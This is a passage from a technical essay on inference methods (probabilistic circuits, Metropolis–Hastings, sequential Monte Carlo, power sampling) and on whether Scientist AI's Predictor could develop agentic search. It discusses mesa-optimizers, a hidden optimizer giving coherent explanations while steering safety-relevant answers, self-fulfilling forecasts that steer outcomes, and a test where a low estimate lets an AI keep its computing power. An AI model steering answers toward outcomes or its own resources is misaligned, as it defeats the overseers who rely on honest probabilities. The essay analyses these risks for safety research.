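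A third arrangement uses a circuit to steer a separate language model. Suppose a sentence must contain the word "winter". At each step the language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a circuit trained to imitate the model computes how likely "winter" is to appear later, given each choice. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the circuit puts the chance of "winter" at 0.1 after the first and 0.4 after the second, multiplying each token's two numbers and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.27 and 0.73. Zhang, Dang, Nanyun Peng and Guy Van den Broeck published such a method in 2023. appliedAI TransferLab's *Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*, the abstract of a talk by Van den Broeck, reports state-of-the-art results in constrained sampling from both language and image models.

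The circuit can enforce the constraint by giving zero probability to any token that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy. The resulting sentences may still not appear with the right frequencies, because the circuit's estimates of how the text will continue are exact only for its own approximation of the language model.

### Circuits as models of the world

Circuits are now a realistic choice when the variables are known in advance, data about them is plentiful, and users will ask many different questions. A diagnostic model with a few hundred findings could meet these conditions. Designers can also build in logical rules, as *How to Turn Your Knowledge Graph Embeddings into Generative Models* does, so that forbidden combinations get a probability of exactly zero. But circuits sacrifice too much accuracy to serve as general models of the world. If a system has to learn from text,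 a circuit would calculate its answers exactly, but from a model that predicts text poorly.

One advantage of probabilistic circuits over a network that answers each query separately is that their answers always obey the rules of probability. A predictor that computes a one-way function f correctly but hedges when asked to invert it violates Bayes' theorem. A circuit can't do this, so its error must be in how it represents f. If a small circuit represented pairs (s, f(s)) accurately, conditioning it on f(s) would invert f. So if no polynomial-size network can invert f, no polynomial-size circuit can represent the pairs accurately. Training would produce a circuit whose answers agree with each other but describe a different function, or only a vague relation between s and f(s).

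Rare evidence is a more ordinary source of error. Leland and Choi prove that a model can be close to the true distribution overall and still give probabilities for particular events that are wrong by an arbitrarily large factor. For example, if a warning sign occurs in one case in 200, a circuit within 0.01 of the truth in total variation could give almost any answer about what follows it. The circuit's calculation would be exact and would not reveal the error.

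## Keeping the iteration in an explicit outer loop

Probabilistic circuits avoid iteration by restricting the model. A designer who doesn't want that restriction can instead write the iteration in ordinary code around the network, as an outer loop whose intermediate states anyone can inspect. The two standard loops for posterior queries are Metropolis–Hastings, the basic form of MCMC, and sequential Monte Carlo (SMC).

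### Metropolis–Hastings

Metropolis–Hastings keeps one guess and repeats three steps.

1. Propose a random change to the guess.
2. Divide the new guess's prior times likelihood by the old guess's. If the program proposes some changes more readily than their reversals, multiply by the probability of proposing the reversal and divide by the probability of proposing the change.
3. Accept the change with a probability equal to this ratio, or always if the ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise keep the old guess and count it again.

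For the coughing patient, the prior times the likelihood is 0.064 for disease A only, 0.090 for B only, 0.018 for both and zero for neither. At each step, the program picks one of the two diseases by a coin flip and proposes adding it to the current guess, or dropping it if it is already there. If the current guess is B only, the program always rejects dropping B, because nothing would then explain the cough, and it accepts adding A with probability 0.018/0.090, or 20%. If the current guess is both diseases, it accepts dropping either one, since each change leads to a more probable guess. In the long run it spends 37.2% of its steps on A only, 52.3% on B only and 10.5% on both, which are the posterior probabilities. The program doesn't have to compute the normalizing constant, because it cancels in the acceptance ratio.

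This convergence requires only weak conditions, which *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) summarizes. The proposals must be able to reach every guess eventually, and the program must not return to the same guess at fixed intervals. But these conditions don't limit how long convergence takes. To get from A only to B only, the program has to pass through "both". If "both" held a billionth of the posterior probability, the program would spend about one step in a billion there, so it could not cross more often than that. In larger models, the guesses between two good explanations may together hold a share of the probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of variables, and the mixing time then grows exponentially.

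### Sequential Monte Carlo with three particles

SMC keeps several guesses, called particles, and builds them up in stages. Suppose rescuers want to reconstruct a lost hiker's route, and the hiker's phone sends a rough position every hour. Each of three particles is a guess at the route so far, and all three start the hour with equal weight.

1. Propose: the program extends each route by an hour, using a model of how hikers walk.
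2. Weight: it multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the new reading if that route were right. If these probabilities are 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, the rescaled weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.
3. Resample: it draws three new particles from the old ones, with replacement, using the weights as probabilities. The routes get 2.1, 0.6 and 0.3 copies on average, and every copy continues with equal weight.

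The effective sample size measures how unequal the weights are. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 1 / (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 1.85. The three weighted routes are therefore equivalent to about 1.85 equally weighted ones. Resampling would preserve all three routes only 8.4% of the time. To avoid losing routes unnecessarily, many programs resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as half the number of particles. With that threshold, the program would skip resampling here and carry the weights into the next hour.

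The average of the three probabilities, 0.167, estimates how likely the new reading was. The product of these averages over all the hours estimates the probability of all the evidence. This estimate is right on average with any number of particles, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) explain in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. But the sampled routes follow the exact posterior only in the limit of infinitely many particles. If the true route fits each reading half as well as a rival for 30 hours, its expected share of the particles falls by a factor of about a billion relative to the rival's, and its last copy will probably disappear before later readings can confirm it. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports a similar loss of diversity when a language model proposes the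 particles.

### Three places for a network

A network can supply the proposals. Bad proposals slow the loop, but the ratios and weights still correct the result in the limit, provided the network never rules out a guess that has positive posterior probability. A network can also supply the score when nobody can write down the likelihood. The loop then converges to whatever distribution the scoring network defines, so running it for longer doesn't correct the network's errors.

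A network can also answer first, with the loop as a fallback. In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024), a trained network draws 2,000 samples from its approximate posterior for each dataset. The program accepts them unless the dataset lies further from the average training dataset than 95% of the training datasets do. Otherwise, it weights each sample by the prior times the likelihood, divided by the density the network gave it. It accepts the weighted samples unless a few of them dominate the weights, in which case it runs 2,048 MCMC chains, starting from the network's samples, until the chains give similar results.

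The table shows how many datasets the program accepted at each stage. The workflow's times include training the network.

| Task | One pass | Reweighting | MCMC | Unresolved | Minutes, workflow | Minutes, MCMC for every dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 | 85 |
| Yes-or-no regression | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 | 688 |
| Perception in mice | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 | 2,217 |
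| Human decisions | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 | 11,594 |

On the human decisions, the program spent 526 of the 659 minutes running MCMC on fewer than 5% of the datasets. The amount of iteration depended on the query, and no network had to learn when to stop. On this task and on the extreme values, chains that started from rejected answers converged sooner than chains that started from random points.

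The first check tests whether the data are unfamiliar, not whether the inference is hard. A typical noisy-parity problem would pass it if the network had trained on such problems, even though the network could give only a hedged answer. Li and colleagues suggest sending every answer through the reweighting stage when accuracy is critical. That would catch more errors, but reweighting can't reveal a mode that none of the network's samples reached.

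### Sampling from language models

A language model can propose text one token at a time, but a query may set a condition on the finished text. Zhao and colleagues trained twist functions, which estimate from a partial text how well it will score once complete. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) uses these estimates to select which partial texts to copy. Errors in the estimates make sampling less efficient but don't change the target distribution, because the last round uses the true score.

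In one experiment, the goal was to sample stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by ordinary sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. With twist functions guiding the resampling, SMC eventually sampled such stories almost exactly. When the twist functions also guided the choice of each token, SMC needed far fewer particles, and resampling no longer made a difference.

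*A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of loop to mathematics. A language model proposes the next step of a solution, and a process reward model, a network trained to grade individual steps, weights it. Accuracy improved 4 to 16 times faster with added computation than with deterministic search methods. Using four particles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model outperformed OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, although both models are now old.

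Puri and colleagues attribute the advantage to sampling. Methods that always keep the highest-scoring solutions exploit the grader's mistakes, while resampling gives lower-scoring solutions some chance of being kept. They contrast their method with search but also call resampling "essentially a probabilistic search". That description is accurate, because the program generates candidates, scores them and uses the scores to choose which to continue.

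Karan and Du's method needs no grader. It aims to sample from the power distribution, which is obtained by raising the model's probability for each complete text to a power, usually the fourth, and rescaling. Suppose only three texts are possible. One begins with "a" and has probability 0.4, and the other two begin with "b" and have probability 0.3 each. With the fourth power, the power distribution gives "a" 61% of the time, because "a" leads to the most probable text. Low-temperature sampling, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately, gives "a" only 16% of the time at the same power.

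To sample from the power distribution, the program has the model write a block of 192 tokens. It then picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything from there, and accepts or rejects the new version by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. After ten attempts, it adds another block. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model, this method solved 74.8% of the problems in MATH-500. Ordinary sampling solved 49.6%, and a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 78.5%. The loop generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Low-temperature sampling, which needs no loop, reached 69.0%, so the loop accounts for less than six points of the gain over ordinary sampling.

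Random rewriting mixes slowly because a solution often depends on a few early decisions. If the model chose its approach within the first 30 tokens of a 3,000-token solution, a random cut lets it reconsider that choice only 1% of the time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) instead proposes cutting where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps. It proves that, for an idealized tree of possible solutions, the mixing time then grows with the number of decisions, not the number of tokens. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also concentrates on uncertain positions and reports speed-ups of up to 12.6 times over the original method.

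Other researchers replaced the MCMC loop. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses weighted particles, while *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) adjusts each token's probability using sampled continuations. Zhou and colleagues implemented both methods for comparison. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50.1 | 4.8 |
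| Low temperature | 68.3 | 6.4 |
| MCMC, random cuts | 73.1 | 9.5 |
| Particles, as in *Power-SMC* | 78.9 | 11.8 |
| Sampled continuations, as in *Scalable Power Sampling* | 78.2 | 10.6 |
| MCMC, cuts at uncertain positions | 79.0 | 13.1 |

The original method did less well in a later paper, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which compared it on newer models with sampling at a moderately low temperature. It gained 2.35 to 3.50 points on MATH-500 but did not improve consistently on two earlier years of the AIME. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and models trained with reinforcement learning stayed 5 to 14 points ahead. The table suggests that a better sampler might improve on this, but these results don't show that a loop can replace training.

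The power distribution is also the wrong target for a posterior predictor, because sampling from it helps a model find a likely answer but does not return answers in proportion to their probabilities. If two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and each corresponds to a single text, power sampling returns the first 97% of the time.

### Scientist AI's Predictor and Explainer

The 2026 design for Scientist AI has two ways of answering a query, both meant to give honest probabilities. The Predictor can answer directly in one pass, which Bengio and colleagues call "system 1", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. In the slower "system 2" mode, a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes ordinary-language statements that bear on the query but whose truth is unknown. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system averages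 its answer over their possible truth values.

Suppose the query is whether a bridge will close this year, given an inspection report, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the main cable is corroded". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.3. It gives closure a probability of 0.8 if the cable is corroded and 0.1 if it isn't. The averaged answer is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. With thirty statements there are about a billion combinations of truth values, so the system samples some of them and averages over the sample. It can also return the statements to the user as an explanation.

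If the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with each other, every choice of statements leads to the same answer in the limit, so Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to make computation more efficient, not an independent source of truth. If the probabilities are inconsistent, the answer depends on which statements are chosen. For example, the direct answer might be 0.15, the average over corrosion 0.31, and the average over some other statement 0.5.

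This loop has no outside standard to correct the Predictor, unlike Metropolis–Hastings with a known likelihood. Drawing more samples reduces sampling noise, but the average converges to what the Predictor's probabilities imply. The slow mode is more accurate only if the Predictor estimates the answers to the smaller questions better than the answer to the original one. This is plausible for a mathematical conjecture, where a proof sketch can justify more confidence than a direct guess. The slow mode wouldn't help with inverting a one-way function unless the Explainer could propose statements that made the inversion easy.

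### Whether a visible loop is safer

Bengio and colleagues want any agency a system needs to be in "explicit, auditable scaffolding code". An outer loop helps because developers can log every proposal, score and rejection. The code specifies when to stop, and a limit such as ten rewrites per block caps the computation however hard the query is. Because the loop supplies sequential steps, developers may also be able to use a shallower network, which reduces the opaque serial depth between readable steps.

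People can inspect more of the scoring function in some systems than in others. In Li and colleagues' tasks, statisticians wrote down the prior and the likelihood, so people can inspect the whole formula. In Puri and colleagues' method, people can see in the code where the grade enters the calculation, but a network produces the grade. The same is true of the Predictor's probabilities in Scientist AI.

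The loop also doesn't restrict what happens within each pass. A network that proposes candidates could compare several internally before it outputs one. The acceptance rule would correct the frequencies of the network's outputs without revealing how the network chose them. A small, shallow proposer network would limit this internal comparison but would probably make the loop slower.

Training can then move the loop's work into the network. Once Zhao and colleagues' learned functions guided each token, the visible resampling step no longer helped. Zhang and colleagues also found that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from a small number of token choices. When they let the trained model choose the token wherever its first choice differed from the base model's, about 4% of positions, they recovered 90.5% of the gain on the AIME. Developers have an incentive to train such choices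 into the weights, since one ordinary response takes much less computation than a long series of rewrites.

Scientist AI's training encourages a similar transfer. The Explainer's statements produce training signals for the Predictor, and the objective penalizes inconsistent probabilities. This pushes the direct answer toward the averaged one, so the Predictor learns to reproduce in one pass what the slow mode computes. It might do this by storing answers rather than running a hidden search, and its depth limits how long a computation it can learn to do in one pass. But as the direct answers improve, users will have less reason to run the slow mode, so the slow mode's log will cover fewer decisions.

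Readable statements can also give a misleading picture of the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging whether an intermediate step is interpretable by checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that step alone, or by asking what training optimized the step to do. Text that a model learned to produce by imitating people will probably be readable, but the case is weaker if training also rewards the text for being useful. The Explainer's statements have to be useful to the Predictor, so they could acquire meanings other than their ordinary ones. Bengio and colleagues expect consistency to prevent this, because a statement with a private meaning would conflict with its paraphrases, translations and consequences. They recommend testing this in any actual system.

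A language model can ignore its written chain of thought when it answers, but Scientist AI computes the average in code, so each statement affects the result in a known way. If the Predictor gave the bridge a 31% chance of closing whether or not the cable was corroded, the statement about corrosion would explain nothing, and a program could flag it. The program could not detect a Predictor whose consistent probabilities came from reasons missing from the statements. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an optimizer hidden in the Predictor's weights could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Their safety bound relies on such Predictors being rare, not on the loop exposing them.

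## Whether repeated posterior computation is search that matters for agency

If the first five premises hold for some queries, a trained predictor works on those queries step by step. The sixth premise is that this work is search of a kind relevant to agency. This premise is hard to assess partly because researchers use "search" and "optimizer" in different ways. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger called optimization notoriously difficult to define.

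### What counts as an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights with a low loss. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it runs no algorithm. If gradient descent produces a network that is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective can differ from the one used in training. For example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red might learn to look for red things, and then fail in a maze with blue doors.

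This definition covers both a program that searches for a satisfying assignment and one that searches for a way to take over a company. Hubinger and colleagues worry about coherent but unsafe objectives. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

Abram Demski objects in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the definition covers selection but not control. A selection process can try any candidate, gets feedback on each, and is judged only by its final output. A controller gets one attempt, and every action counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly several courses and keep the best, and it may steer by a formula without comparing alternatives. A chess program combines selection and control, since it has to play each game well and searches for its moves. Demski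 thinks systems become agent-like before they combine the two. If so, a predictor could steer events without searching.

Beren Millidge, in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes direct from amortized optimizers. A direct optimizer computes a solution for each new situation, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer applies a map that it learned from earlier solutions. One of Millidge's examples of direct optimization is fitting a posterior to a single observation, which involves no preference about the world. Finding a direct optimizer inside a predictor would therefore not show that the predictor had goals.

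LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, uses a broader definition. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) says agency comes in degrees and depends on affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. A goal-directed system favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. In the paper's example, a classifier trained with ordinary log loss has no preference, but it does have one if its designer gives one class double weight. At the clinic, doubling the weight of patients with disease A would raise the best answer for a coughing patient from 47.7% to 64.6%, although the evidence is the same.

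### Six computations compared

These definitions suggest asking whether a repeated computation compares candidates, what its score measures, whether it can affect anything beyond its answer, and whether anything carries over to the next query.

| Computation | Compares candidates? | What the score measures | Effects beyond the answer | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact filtering of a hidden state | No | Fit to observations | None | Nothing |
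| Belief propagation | No | Fit to evidence | None | Nothing |
| MCMC over theories | Yes | Prior times likelihood | None | Nothing, if each query starts a new chain |
| Satisfiability solver | Yes | Satisfied clauses | None | Nothing |
| Tree search over actions | Yes | Value of the outcome | Yes, if something carries out the action | The changed situation |
| Predictor that chooses its own experiments | Yes | Expected gain in knowledge | Yes | New data |

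Whether a computation counts as search can depend on a detail of the method. To locate the lost hiker, an exact filter could divide the map into squares, multiply each square's probability by the likelihood of the new phone reading, and rescale. This isn't search, because the filter updates every square without selecting among them. The particle method handles the same query by proposing, scoring and copying guesses, which is search. Both methods approach the same posterior and have the same effects on the world, so it would be odd if only one of them raised a safety concern.

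MCMC and satisfiability solvers compare candidates, but their scores don't depend on what anyone wants to happen. MCMC is as likely to accept a theory that predicts disaster as an equally well-supported theory that predicts prosperity.

It matters how the result of a tree search is used. A chess program plays the move it finds. A predictor might run the same search to forecast a grandmaster's next move, and the scores inside the tree would still measure who wins. But training rewards the predictor for giving high probability to the move the grandmaster actually made. If this grandmaster often blunders when short of time, the best forecast in that situation gives the blunder a high probability.

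A predictor that chooses its own experiments is harder to classify. Its score measures knowledge, but its experiments change the world, and a system rewarded for learning would favour outcomes that let it run more experiments. Scientist AI isn't meant to choose experiments. If two theories fit the data equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues want it to average over both without looking for an experiment to decide between them. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares it to a theoretical scientist who only tries to understand existing data.

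The later design by Bengio and colleagues permits a call to an outside tool if it reduces the error on the current query and if the result enters the Predictor only as evidence. Success for any learned component that selects the calls should mean a lower training loss. This seems safe enough for a database lookup. It is less reassuring for a request that starts laboratory work, although both calls could reduce the same error.

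### Planning as a posterior query

The distinction between fit to evidence and preference among outcomes is less firm than it appears in the table, because planning can itself be a posterior query. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) adds a yes-or-no variable to each step of a model of the world. The variable is true with probability e^r, where r is the reward for that step and is at most zero, so that e^r is a valid probability. Conditioning on all these variables being true means assuming that every step went well, and the posterior over actions then favours the ones with high rewards.

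If a courier can choose between two routes with total rewards of −1 and −3, and each route's outcome is deterministic, the probabilities of success are 0.368 and 0.050. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the better route is 88%.

Belief propagation can plan in longer problems. Starting from the last step, it passes back a message for each state and action, giving the probability that everything from there on goes well. The logarithms of these messages are softened versions of the values that planning algorithms compute. When outcomes are deterministic, the update is the Bellman backup, the standard way to compute an action's value from the value of the state it leads to. Belief propagation can therefore do what a search over actions does without comparing any candidates.

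The two problems have different answers when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe action has a reward of −1, and a risky one has a reward of 0 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is much worse on average, at −5. But its probability of success is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × e^−10, or about 0.50, compared with 0.37 for the safe action, so the posterior favours it by 58% to 42%. This happens because success is evidence of good luck as well as good choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference. Levine corrects it with a variational method.

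Planning as inference is also used in practice. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it underlies a planning method based on sequential Monte Carlo and some methods for running language models.

An honest predictor can therefore produce plans. If someone asks what steps a company took, given that it cornered the market, the most probable answers will resemble a strategy for cornering the market. The computation only fits evidence, but the question includes success as part of that evidence. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* would call a system built around such queries explicitly agentic, because the source of the goal is visible. Its concern is implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Fornasiere and colleagues propose to stop public users from asking how agents would behave, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug. That could block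 requests for plans, but it wouldn't stop a network from assuming success internally. The updates would look similar whether the user or the network supplied the assumption, so someone inspecting the network would have to find out what it was treating as given.

### Predicting people who plan

A predictor might acquire planning machinery because it has to predict planners. Hubinger and colleagues argue that reasoning about people probably involves reasoning about optimization, and that a system that can do this could reuse the same machinery to do its own optimization. Training data that isn't about people can also require such reasoning if people wrote it.

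"Risks from Learned Optimization" also gives a simple model of when training would favour search. Training has P bits of optimization power, where each bit halves the number of remaining options, and the network must handle N situations that each need a different response. Building a network that can itself do x bits of search uses f(x) bits. Training divides the rest equally among the situations, so each gets (P − f(x))/N + x bits in total. Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With ten situations, the best amount of search is 5 bits, which raises each situation's total only from 1,000 to 1,002.5. With a thousand situations, the best amount is 100 bits, which raises it from 10 to 100.

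This supports the fourth and fifth premises more than the sixth. Search becomes worthwhile when queries are too varied for stored answers to cover, but the model does not specify what the network would search for. In a posterior predictor, the training loss rewards finding better probabilities.

Labelling the training data by source doesn't remove the need to model planning. Scientist AI records most text as something a particular source said, so that the Predictor won't adopt the source's goals, but the Predictor still has to predict what sources say. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would keep enough information to recover the next-word predictions of an ordinary language model, so it would need whatever understanding of human plans those predictions require.

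That understanding would become dangerous only after further changes. A routine for predicting a shopper might take the shopper's goal and options as input and return a likely choice. To steer events, the network would have to run the routine with a lasting goal, replace the shopper's options with its own possible answers, and output the result instead of the probability it computed. Posterior training doesn't reward any of these changes, and answers that misreport the probability raise the loss. But a network that already has the routine needs fewer changes to start steering events than one that has to develop planning from scratch.

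### Whether a single pass leaves room for search

Millidge thinks current architectures make a powerful internal optimizer hard to build, because a forward pass has a fixed length, no recurrence and no support for the branching that tree search needs. He is unsure about this and says that larger networks or new architectures could change it.

Fixed depth only partly limits search, even in a network without loops. The opaque serial depth of the Gemma 3 models may be thousands of elementary steps, and a wide layer can score many branches at once. A single pass could easily handle the 81 sequences that come from looking four moves ahead with three options at each move, but not the 729 million that come from looking six moves ahead with 30 options. So a pass has room for shallow search, or for deeper search if learned judgment eliminates most of the options.

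Recurrent designs remove much of the obstacle. Hubinger and colleagues expect recurrence and memory to favour internal optimizers, since a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a computation. The looped puzzle networks are a first test of this, and most of the evidence suggests that they refined a single estimate. This suggests that a loop can improve answers without leading the network to compare candidates, though we can infer little from small puzzle networks about a large looped model that predicts people.

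Conjecture's post also discusses search spread across several passes, where a language model hides information in its output for later passes to use. Scientist AI's Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which removes the most direct way to carry information from one query to the next. Within a query, though, its slow mode passes the Explainer's statements from one step to another.

### Rewards for accuracy and rewards for outcomes

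Bengio and colleagues respond to the worry about intractable posteriors by arguing that a Predictor that can't compute the posterior will make errors, but that those errors don't "reintroduce a reward signal for steering the world". They base this on consequence-invariant training, which never selects a network for the effects of releasing its answers. Trainers may teach the Predictor to forecast those effects, but may not reward it for causing any of them or choose between saved versions of the network according to how accurate their forecasts proved after release.

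Accuracy after release is an unsafe target because a forecast can make itself come true. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and any published probability of a step to the right between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability. A predictor could announce 75% whenever the marker was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. Starting from 0, the marker would reach 10 after 20 steps on average and then stay nearby. The predictor would be perfectly calibrated while steering the marker, and it could do this with a simple rule and no search. Demski's point about control applies here, since ruling out internal search would not rule out this kind of steering.

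The formal definition of consequence invariance does exclude this rule. It applies to relabellings of future events that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as exchanging left and right. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answer to a query and its relabelled version, so any pull towards +10 must come with an equal pull towards −10. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this property. A partly trained network will make lopsided errors, so they require only that training treat a network and its relabelled counterpart alike.

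The protection is incomplete because a rule that holds the marker at 0 is unchanged when left and right are swapped, so the symmetry doesn't exclude it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and acknowledge that the requirement is hard to check from a network's answers. They have not yet worked out exactly how the formal definition relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

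Training could still produce a dangerous network by accident, and the paper's main theorem bounds the probability of this. It counts a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail, compared with never answering, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. The theorem groups Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Let C be a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

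probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is short. Within each band the share is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. The hard part is showing that C and R are small. If R is 10^−12 and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a billion. With the same R and a C of 10^12, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the 2025 talk, Bengio makes a similar point about Go. If one move in a hundred is good, a random player makes 100 good moves in a row with probability 10^−200. The negative logarithm of that probability, about 664 bits, could serve as a score for agency. The 2026 paper describes a hypothetical Predictor acting as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it would have to approve 100 bad messages to each. If 1% of Predictors in a band make any given error, and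 the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000.

Hitting a small target is not enough to show that a system has agency. A solver that finds the only solution to a formula with 664 variables hits a target about as small as the one in Go. Bengio's definition of agency also requires a system to achieve its goals in the world despite chance and opposition, which the solver doesn't do.

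A more serious weakness of the chatbot calculation is that a network's errors all come from the same weights, so they may not be independent. If one random Predictor in a million had a single flaw that made it approve every manipulative message, R would be at least 10^−6. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer the chatbot figure only as an illustration.

The theorem also depends on the guarantee about C, which Bengio and colleagues state as a requirement and support with an informal argument. They argue that because no training signal depends on consequences, training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something that does influence training. The wider safety case also assumes that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail and that nobody has slanted the prior or the data.

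The paper gives a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about C. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. But this result helps least on hard queries, because for some of them no feasible amount of computation brings the Predictor close to the right answer.

### How rewarded search could weaken the bound

A general planning routine could provide the accidental correlation. Suppose that in some loss band, one in a million random Predictors contains such a routine. If one in a thousand of those is dangerous and practically none of the others are, the dangerous share is one in a billion. Now suppose the routine helps predict people, so nearly every Predictor in the band has it after training. The dangerous share rises to one in a thousand, so C must be at least about a million, even though training rewarded only accuracy.

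Consequence invariance doesn't prevent this, because the routine spreads by improving predictions. A more detailed version of the bound allows for it with a term for how much any feature visible to training can raise the dangerous share. Bengio and colleagues expect this term to depend on the number of coordinated errors a harm requires, not on the far larger number of queries a Predictor can answer. This is plausible if the errors have separate causes, but a single misdirected planning routine could cause thousands of consistent errors.

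The figures in this example are invented, and the real values of C and R can't be computed directly. The one-in-a-thousand figure matters most, because if Predictors that can plan are no more likely to be dangerous than others with the same loss, rewarding the routine doesn't raise C.

The training loss might not reveal which Predictors are dangerous, because errors on a few rare safety queries barely change the average.

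Much of the computation useful for answering hard queries has little to do with planning. Representing someone's goals doesn't help a network track shuffled cards or find a planted clique, but it can help the network forecast what a capable person or AI system will do. The sixth premise is therefore most plausible for a general predictor trained on human text, and much less plausible for a network that diagnoses coughs. Hubinger and colleagues likewise suggest that restricting systems to narrow tasks could make internal optimizers less likely.

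### Tests that could settle it

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer, because neural networks were hard to interpret and "optimizer" had no precise general definition. The four questions are narrower, and some suggest experiments.

To test whether a network compares candidate answers, researchers could look in its internal state for several candidates and for a quantity that tracks how good each one is. They could then change that quantity for one candidate. If the output shifts towards or away from that candidate as expected, the network is using a score. Finding the information isn't enough, because HRM's internal state held information about broken rules that the network didn't appear to use.

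To find out what the score measures, researchers could write pairs of queries with the same evidence but different stakes. Two simulated companies might face equally strong evidence of fraud, but a low estimate would let an AI system keep its computing power in only one case. If the stakes aren't evidence about fraud, honest probabilities would be the same for both. In artificial worlds with a known symmetry, such as the one with the marker, they could also compare a query with its mirror image.

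Researchers would need a different experiment to test whether a network reuses its planning machinery on other questions. They could find the components that help it predict chess players or negotiators, disable them, and ask questions that don't depend on anyone's plans, such as whether a bridge design will fail under load. Some general loss of accuracy would be unsurprising, since components often have several uses, but a consistent shift towards answers that favour one outcome would be more worrying.

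Bengio and colleagues propose tests of the bound. One is to compare networks with similar losses and check whether gradients, curvature or the optimizer's internal state predict which ones are dangerous, using some measurable stand-in for danger. Researchers could also check whether the presence of a planning routine predicts this. Another test is to search narrow loss bands for dangerous networks. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Low-loss bands are the hardest to study. Networks with random weights almost never predict well, so researchers can't measure the starting share there by drawing random networks, and would need methods that sample networks at a chosen loss.
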